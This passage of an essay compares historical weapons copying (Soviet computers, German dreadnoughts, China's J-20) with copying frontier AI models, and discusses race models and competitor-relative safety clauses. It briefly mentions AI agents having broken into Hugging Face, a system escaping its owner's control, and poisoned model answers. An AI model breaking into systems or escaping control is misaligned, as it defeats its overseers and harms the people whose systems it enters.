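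The critics' case has a weakness. The military also funded original designs throughout, including the Elbrus supercomputers, and these suffered from the same slow, unreliable Soviet chips. A country that can't make good chips will fall behind with any architecture. But copying did guarantee a minimum lag. If the leader releases a new generation every six years and the copier needs seven years to reproduce one, the copier will always be a generation behind, however good its engineers are, because they can't start on a machine the leader hasn't revealed. The Soviet Union might have been just as far behind with its own designs, but it would have had a chance of doing better.

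The computer project differed from the atomic bomb project mainly in its effect on the designers. The bomb designers copied once, for one urgent purpose, whereas copying became the computer designers' normal way to develop the next machine. Software was the reason for copying, and it also made copying hard to stop, because any original design would have had to do without the programs that users now relied on.

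### The Farewell documents

By the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, had a department for collecting Western technology. In 1981 one of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents on what the Soviet Union had stolen and what it still wanted, and France shared them with the United States. The evidence for this part of the story is good. In 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials.

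Much less is certain about the sabotage that followed. Gus Weiss, who worked on the affair at the White House, wrote in the CIA's journal in the 1990s that the agency had used the Soviet shopping list to pass on faulty technology. His examples include altered computer chips, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline, and defective plans for chemical plants. Weiss was in a position to know, but he was describing his own success, and outsiders can't check how much damage the faulty designs did.

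The most famous claim comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another former White House official, who wrote that software with a planted fault caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No record from the time has confirmed it. A former KGB officer who had worked in the region denied it, and some engineers doubt that the pipeline used software of that kind. The story is too uncertain to cite as an example of what sabotage can do.

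Even modest sabotage could have slowed Soviet copying if engineers there found out about it. If five stolen designs in a hundred contain a planted fault and nobody knows which five, the country copying them has to test all hundred, which uses up some of the time that stealing was meant to save. An AI developer that fears poisoned answers from a rival's model has the same problem.

### Germany's dreadnoughts

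In 1906 Britain's Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines and a main armament of only large guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany's first equivalent entered service in 1909. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany took three to five years to match the Dreadnought in general, although Britain had some fifty years of accumulated experience.

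Germany built the new kind of battleship despite resistance from its own navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that bigger and costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for them. His navy had known about the new design since 1903 but went on developing obsolete ones until late 1905, and he had obstructed German research on turbines. Once the navy changed its mind, German industry caught up quickly. Krupp, the steel company, could make six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight-inch armour from a leading British firm. By 1911 German companies without foreign partners were building modern turbines.

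The British and German fleets fought at Jutland in 1916. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German ones hit, so their gunnery was about equally accurate. Germany's ships were good, but it had too few of them. When the war began, Britain had about three dreadnoughts in service for every two German ones, and after Jutland the German battle fleet spent most of its time in port. Germany turned increasingly to submarines, which could sink merchant ships without first defeating the Royal Navy.

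The new battleship had looked like an opportunity for Germany because it devalued Britain's large fleet of older ones. But Britain had more shipyards and, as an island, could afford to spend far more on its navy than on its army. Germany had France and Russia on its borders. A German dreadnought cost about 50% more than the battleship before it and was too wide for the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, which took from 1907 to 1914 to widen. When Germany's generals became more worried about a land war, the government cut the naval budget.

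If Germany had kept building older battleships, they would have lost to Britain's new ones. It could instead have stopped trying to rival the Royal Navy, which would have saved a great deal of money and perhaps preserved Britain's goodwill. Germany succeeded technically in matching the new ship, but its strategy of rivaling the Royal Navy probably could not have worked.

Rome had more success copying a Carthaginian warship in the third century BC, according to the Greek historian Polybius. The Romans had little experience of naval war when the ship ran aground near Sicily and they captured it. They used it as the pattern for a fleet of 100 large warships and trained the rowers on benches on land. The copies were clumsy and the crews were beginners, so the Romans added a boarding bridge with a spike on the underside. When the bridge dropped onto an enemy ship, the spike held the two ships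 together and Roman soldiers ran across. Rome won its first major sea battle this way in 260 BC.

Polybius was writing about a century later and liked a good story. Rome's Greek allies already had ships and sailors, so the Romans were probably less helpless than he suggests. The bridge may have made their ships unstable, and they seem to have abandoned it after storms destroyed much of their fleet. But it suited a navy with excellent infantry and poor sailors. Germany, by contrast, built good dreadnoughts but was trying to beat Britain at the kind of war Britain was best prepared for.

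### Are weapons getting harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become too complicated for latecomers to gain an advantage by using the leader's research without paying for it, as they could in 1906. Most scholars of international relations had long assumed that latecomers have this advantage. The delays in the main modern cases are at least consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument.

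| Original | First service or use | Copy or counterpart | First service or test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | 1906 | German Nassau class | 1909 | 3 years |
| B-29 bomber | 1944 | Tu-4 | 1949 | 5 years |
| American plutonium bomb | 1945 | First Soviet bomb | 1949 | 4 years |
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1972 | 7 years |
| F-22 fighter | 2005 | Chinese J-20 | 2017 | 12 years |

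Five cases can't establish a trend, especially when the copiers started from such different positions. Gilli and Gilli give better reasons to expect one. By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, and among *n* components the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A system with 500 components has about 125,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion, so a 600-fold increase in components produces about a 360,000-fold increase in pairs. Most components don't affect each other, so the number of pairs overstates the work, but somebody still has to find the interactions that matter. The designers of the original found many of them through years of testing, and a copier who changes a material or a supplier may create new ones. Rivkin's model of interdependent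 choices predicts similar trouble for companies that copy rivals.

Tolerances have also become tighter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the shape that hides a stealth aircraft from radar. Knowledge that one person once held is also now spread across a large organisation. Fuchs could describe the essentials of a bomb by himself, but more than 6,000 engineers have worked on the American F-35 fighter, and a defector could bring only a small part of their combined knowledge.

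Manufacturing can be an obstacle too. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union overcame this obstacle in the early 1980s by buying suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.

### China's stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli chose to study China's attempt to match the F-22 because it should have been easy if the usual theory were right. Chinese hackers reportedly took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited Western engineers, worked with Western aerospace companies, and acquired an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Its military spending rose roughly tenfold between 1991 and 2017.

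China's J-20 fighter took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22. China had particular trouble with engines. It spent about $22 billion on them between 2010 and 2015, but still put the J-20 into service with engines that were too weak. An earlier Chinese fighter, based on a Russian one, at one point needed an engine overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian original.

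The copy wasn't much cheaper either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14% to 20%, but those figures imply 16% to 30%. Even 30% is a modest saving for an aircraft they consider worse, made in a country with lower wages.

They also point out that the United States would struggle to copy its own aircraft. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and six years later the Air Force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion. Part of that money would pay for factories and tools, so the figure does not measure lost knowledge alone.

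The biggest weakness in the Chinese case is that the evidence ends in early 2019. Since then China has fitted better engines of its own, and by most outside estimates it has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China couldn't catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail. That still looks right, but a reader in 2019 could easily have expected the gap to last longer than it has.

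China may also have copied the wrong part of American air power. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis that concludes Chinese strategists wrongly credit American success to stealth technology itself, rather than to its use as one part of a larger air operation. The Air Force has an obvious interest in believing that its skill matters more than its equipment, but the other parts of an air operation are much harder for a rival to observe than an aircraft.

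### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), objects that the two main cases are too different to compare. The Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technology, while stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley suggests that precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern counterpart to the Dreadnought, as they also combine existing technology. China has mastered these weapons better than stealth.

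In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on parts that had barely left the laboratory. They add that the F-22 was less revolutionary than it seems, since its designers built on earlier stealth aircraft. One of those earlier American aircraft looked as large as a golf ball on radar, and the F-22 looks as large as a marble. Their reply is fair on both cases, but it doesn't cover precision-guided weapons. The most complex weapons have probably become harder to copy, while many simpler and very destructive ones have not.

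Farley points out that many industrial countries could build missiles, chemical weapons and even nuclear weapons, but choose not to or have signed treaties against it. Such treaties exist partly because the technical barriers are too low to stop countries from building the weapons. He also thinks legal trade and joint production may spread technology better than hacking does. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) gives a similar reason for expecting China to do better than the Soviet Union. Soviet spies were trying to get into industries from which their country was largely shut out, whereas Chinese factories and universities already belong to the networks that produce the technology.

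In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who can adopt a military innovation depends mainly on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He puts less weight on how hard the weapon is to make. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so very few countries have a serious carrier fleet. Suicide bombing is cheap, but in Horowitz's account it requires so much organisational change that some long-established armed groups never took it up.

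In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) defended their earlier article, which disputed adoption capacity theory as an explanation for suicide bombing and stressed tactical incentives instead. For advanced weapons, the two theories are easier to combine than the arguments suggest. A country has to be able to build the weapon and then reorganise itself to use it, and it can fail at either. Tirpitz's Germany had the industry to build dreadnoughts before its navy was willing to have them. China seems to have had the opposite problem with its J-20 fighter, because the government was enthusiastic but had to wait years for engines.

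### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Every Tu-4 needed its own aluminium, engines and workers, but an AI model's weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy perfectly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. The stolen files on the F-22 could only help someone trying to build an aircraft, but the 50 terabytes that Chinese hackers reportedly took from the Pentagon would have held 25 such models, each ready to run.

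Gilli and Gilli expected in 2019 that imitation would keep getting harder as weapons used more software and AI. This is reasonable for a fighter, whose software is useless without the aircraft. But a language model runs on chips that many companies own, and software for running it is freely available. Its complexity does not protect it, because a thief can copy a trillion numbers without understanding any of them. Developers therefore have to rely on secrecy and security for the protection that a jet engine gets from its complexity.

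The comparison is closer when the copier does not have the weights. A developer that works from a rival's paper is more like the Soviet physicists with Fuchs's description, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect the kind of trouble the DAPO team had with DeepSeek's recipe. The comparison also holds for hardware. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China has spent years trying to match them. A Chinese developer can download a model in an afternoon and still be short of chips to train the next one, much as the Soviet physicists had a bomb design long before they had the plutonium.

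Copying an AI model exactly also loses the main benefit of the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29. Soviet industry learned so much because the B-29 was hard to copy, and hundreds of factories had to improve before the copy could fly. A developer can download a model's weights without learning anything, and a deadline gives it a good excuse not to try. In this respect, a company that always builds on somebody else's latest model is more likely to end up like the Soviet computer industry than like Tupolev.

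A second-best system may be worth more in AI than in air combat. Gilli and Gilli argue in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second-best weapons may be worth little when they have to hide from a particular enemy's sensors, as fighters and submarines do. A slightly worse aircraft may be lost if the enemy detects it first, but a slightly worse chatbot still answers most questions. A system for attacking or defending computer networks is probably closer to the fighter, since it may face the rival's system directly.

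In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz calls AI "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget", and rejects the search for an AI equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear weapon. He also warns against equating a technical breakthrough with government adoption. He worries that American companies will make breakthroughs that the American government is slow to use, and that China may get the technology later but adopt it faster. If he is right, a country that copies a model a year late could still benefit from it sooner than the country that invented it.

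## Does matching a rival's dangerous capability reduce risk or add to it?

The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949, when it tested its copy of the American bomb. Many people believe this made war between the two countries less likely, because each had to fear the other's retaliation. But it also gave a second government bombs that it could misuse or set off by accident. Matching a rival's most dangerous AI system can likewise prevent some disasters and cause others.

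### What a second developer can prevent

Deterrence is probably the weakest reason for matching a rival's capability. A country can answer an AI-assisted attack with sanctions or ordinary weapons, whether or not it has a comparable model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions proposals for the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres, and these threats would not require an equally good model either. Deterrence also doesn't help against a system that has escaped its owner's control, because the owner never chose to attack.

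Defence is a better reason to match a rival's dangerous capability, because a bank that wants to find the flaws in its software before a criminal does needs a model about as good as the criminal's. The bank usually doesn't care who made the model, so a second developer helps most when the first one turns defenders away. For example, Anthropic does not serve customers in China, so a Chinese hospital that wants the same protection may need a Chinese model.

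Some safety research needs strong models too. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers with weaker models could not study them. This is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells frontier models. Much of the research on inherited flaws, including the owl experiment, used small models or models that someone else had built. A safety team could also ask a rival for access, but the rival might refuse to share the weights or stop cooperating if the results were embarrassing.

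A developer may also want a strong model so that governments will listen to it. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. One was Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, so a company can evidently join without matching the leading models. Joining may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop.

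The fear of monopoly is a stronger reason to match a rival. A developer far ahead of everyone else could charge what it liked, and a government that controlled it could gain enormous power over other countries and its own citizens. Nobody outside the developer would know enough to challenge its judgement about safety. Formal models of AI races mostly leave these dangers out. Gan's coordinated outcome, for instance, maximises what the labs receive, without counting the effects on their customers. So even if such models show that fewer competitors would mean fewer accidents, they can't show that the world would be better off.

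Another argument for catching up comes from a model of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety. In the cooperative pattern they describe, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed until it draws level. The leader may go somewhat beyond what is safe, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once both firms are at the edge of what is safe, they advance only as fast as safety does.

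Catching up is therefore part of what leads the firms in this game to restrain themselves. But this pattern is stable only if disaster is likely enough to frighten both firms. When the risk is low, they race, and matching the leader only adds a second firm to the race.

### What a leader can do with its lead

A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to test its system and still be first. If a rival is only a month behind, the developer loses its lead by pausing that long. When rivals copy the leader's system, they shorten its lead, which leaves a careful leader less time to spend on safety.

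*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a formula for how long a follower takes to catch up:

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta\,G}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the leading developer pauses when its lead equals 12 months of the follower's own research. If none of the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the spread of knowledge also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about eight months. If it closes a fifth, the follower needs about six, which would barely give the leader time to finish its tests before losing first place.

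The paper warns that a country's rules for slowing its own developers can raise global risk by letting trailing rivals catch up. Governments therefore have a reason to hesitate before slowing a leader that others are copying.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also divert resources from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, even if its rival might race, because it makes a catastrophe more likely and makes the rival more likely to race as well. The paper therefore rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has to race because it does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

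### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

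Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with a probability of 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

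$$s=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities can make matters worse. For the same values of μ and *e*, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
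|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

When everybody knows everything, the best team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a rival narrows the gap to 0.2 by copying, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, even though the rival neither wins the race nor builds anything dangerous itself.

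However, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If capability matters a great deal (μ = 5) and enmity is moderate (*e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The model assumes a single finish line, after which only the winner's safety counts. Real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from a rival's accidents and copy its safety methods. Safety doesn't always slow them down either, since some customers will pay more for a reliable system. The percentages in the table depend on the values I chose for μ and *e*, so they are useful for seeing which way the danger moves but not as forecasts.

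### What later models change

Whether knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race. In the race model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) instead models a race in which the size of the lead affects the chance of winning. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Overall, the paper finds that states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which tempts it to break a shared pause.

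*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each moves more of its budget to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect a net loss from succeeding. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

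The same research gives some support to copying carefully. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could make its private competitors more cautious, and a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead others to slow down. The effect of a new entrant therefore depends on what kind of developer it is. But a company that has just rushed to match a rival may find it hard to convince anyone that it will go slowly.

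Copying a rival's technology could also lead a state to deploy something it would otherwise have left alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that compete over risky technology, finds that when rivalry is moderate, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Copying can also make first place less valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that two countries can sustain a joint pause more easily when the winner's advantage is small. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each bears all of the danger that its research adds, so they all slow down to the pace they would have agreed on. Instant copying would presumably weaken the race similarly, but real copies arrive months later, so the leader still gets a head start worth racing for.

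Gan also models a race in which three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule on speed, the labs take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. The more useful finding is that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the benefit that a common rule would bring.

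People in an experiment behaved somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

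The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. In the experiment, a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

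### Counting accidents

If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 5%, the chance is 5% for one developer, about 10% for two and about 23% for five. These figures assume that the developers' risks are independent. But copies often share flaws, and strong models tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody copied. The table shows how the chance changes if part of each developer's 5% comes from a flaw that would affect them all at once.

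| Developers | No shared risk | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |

In the last column, a perfect copy adds nothing to the chance of a disaster, but if a disaster happens, all five systems fail at once. With independent risks, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. If people rely on one developer's system to contain another's, independent risks are much better, even though at least one system is more likely to fail.

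Shared safety knowledge lowers every developer's risk, and the formula shows how far that risk must fall to offset the addition of a newcomer. To keep the total at 5%, two developers would each need a risk of about 2.5%, and five would each need about 1%. A second developer therefore makes the world safer only if its research, or the pressure it puts on the first, cuts both developers' risk by more than half. That is a demanding condition, and a company that copied the capability quickly and skipped the research is unlikely to meet it.

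The formula also assumes that every holder of a capability adds risk directly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that risk depends only on the leader's capability level, as if disaster struck when technology first crossed some unknown threshold. A follower then adds no direct risk, though it may push the leader across the threshold sooner. This assumption seems reasonable for a disaster that depends on an unprecedented ability, but it fits theft and misuse badly, because every additional holder gives thieves another target and criminals another service to try.

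### "It exists already"

A developer that copies a rival's system can argue that it adds little risk because people can already get the same capability elsewhere. The risk a system adds to what already exists is called marginal risk. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this argument. For example, a model that explains only what any chemistry textbook explains has not made the world more dangerous.

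Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examine what happens when developers use a competitor's model as the baseline for assessing risk. They found signs of this practice in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They note that it would be strange in most industries. An airline, for example, could hardly ask a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers.

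OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development too. But if a competitor releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI's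 model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It also allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that the risk Anthropic added would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version drops an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a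 significant lead over a competitor. The old clause concerned a competitor's weak safeguards, but under the new policy a competitor that is merely close behind can change what Anthropic does. The danger of small leads in the race model is therefore relevant here.

The companies can reasonably argue that if a terrorist can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on their own models inconvenience honest customers and stop nobody. Safeguards also cost money, and a careful company doesn't make the world safer by losing its customers to a careless one. Williams and colleagues agree that this argument is intuitively reasonable, but they doubt that companies can tell when it is true.

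A company would first have to know that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The company would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, but competitors keep many of them secret. The company also has a motive to overestimate the danger of the competitor's model and underestimate its safeguards.

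Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards leave the overall danger of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because different models have different strengths. The conditions are even harder to meet for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms its own users in addition to those harmed by the first.

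### How small additions lower the standard

Suppose four companies each receive 1,000 requests from people who intend harm, and each blocks 99% of them. In total, 40 requests succeed. One company then weakens its safeguards to save money and blocks only 90%, so it lets 100 through and the total rises to 130.

The second company sees that it is now much stricter than a competitor. It lowers its own rate to 92%, still stricter than the competitor's, and lets 80 requests through instead of 10, which brings the total to 200. The third company does the same, and then the fourth, which brings the total to 340, more than eight times the original number. Yet three of the four companies can truthfully say that they remained safer than the company that lowered its rate first.

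Each step also looks smaller than the one before as a share of the total. The second company's change raises the total by 54%, the third's by 35% and the fourth's by 26%, although each lets through the same 70 additional requests. Under the accident formula, each new developer adds less risk than the one before. If five developers each have an independent 5% risk, the fifth adds about four percentage points to the total. With 20 such developers, the total risk is 64%, and one more adds less than two points. A developer that looks only at its own addition will therefore find it easiest to justify when the total risk is already highest.

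Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version of this decline, in which one careless company leads the others to lower their standards, and a gradual one that nobody notices. OpenAI's promise to announce any change makes the gradual version less likely. Its promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps less, because the least careful developer still sets the standard that everyone else has to exceed.

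Courts have already dealt with the argument that a harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. A developer that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor might be in a particularly weak position, since it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

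There is little sign so far that OpenAI has used its clause, even after Kimi K3 was released in July with weak safeguards against cyberattacks. In August OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment throughout training. It had its own strong reason to do so, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. But OpenAI could still use the clause in a later year, if business is worse and the memory of that incident has faded.

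### The copy that stayed private

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it for disinformation. A few months later Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated that version and would publish it. He thought that the public should get used to convincing fake text and that anyone with enough computing power could do what he had done.

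Connor Leahy planned to release his replica of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he explained that his main concern was the precedent he would set, rather than GPT-2 itself. He argued that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous system, and that developers would need to be in the habit of holding back by then. Releasing GPT-2 over OpenAI's objections would help establish the opposite habit.

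Leahy's decision did little to delay the model's spread. Two Brown University graduates published their own replication in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Leahy's copy was also weaker than the original. Judged only by marginal risk, he gave up some fame for nothing. But he was arguing for a habit of restraint, which depends on people holding back even when it seems pointless, and the outcome for one model can't settle whether he was right.

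Leahy himself did not keep the habit. In 2020 he helped to found EleutherAI, a collective that tried to replicate GPT-3 and published the weights of the models it trained. He argued then that large companies already had such models, and that outside researchers needed them to work on safety. He had changed sides in about a year, and both positions were sensible. A different baseline partly explains the change, since several companies were building large language models by then.

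### A month alone at the front

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in three of ten runs. No model had completed it before. In May the institute reported the same result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed the attack once in July.

Ten runs are too few to show that the first two models are equally good. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, Anthropic was the only developer with this capability for just about a month. Training a model takes longer than that, so OpenAI almost certainly developed the capability in GPT-5.5 through its own research, not by copying Anthropic.

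The case against matching is weaker in one respect, because one developer's restraint doesn't prevent the capability from existing. If OpenAI had decided in April not to match Mythos, Mythos would still have had the capability, and an open-weight model would have had some of it by July. Anthropic could make the same argument about its decision to build Mythos, since GPT-5.5 was about to arrive. But if both companies reason this way, each takes the other's model as given, and neither considers itself responsible for a capability that exists because both built it.

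The month's lead may still have been useful. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could look for flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 back, defenders might have had until July to do this, though they would also have had one fewer model to defend themselves with.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do the opposite of matching a rival. If another project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

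The promise applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If OpenAI kept the promise, the leading project would have less reason to hurry and more people to work on safety. It would also have more power and one fewer competitor to check it.

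OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets the conditions, so it can always find that the rival is not careful enough or not close enough. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Felstead lists agreements to restrict output among the forms of cooperation that could attract regulators' attention, and one leading company's promise to stop competing with another closely resembles such an agreement.

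OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked its pledge to help a competitor. Felstead still treated the pledge as part of the charter in 2025, but it is unclear how much it influences the company, which has since raised enormous sums from investors who expect it to win. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Slowing down together is much easier to promise than helping a competitor win, because OpenAI could keep competing.

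## What can a lagging developer do instead of copying?

A lagging developer has easier options than helping its rival win. It can pay for a stronger company's technology, learn from published models, design systems that work within its own limits, or serve customers the leader neglects. It can also copy the leader's safety practices without copying its capabilities.

### Apple pays for Gemini

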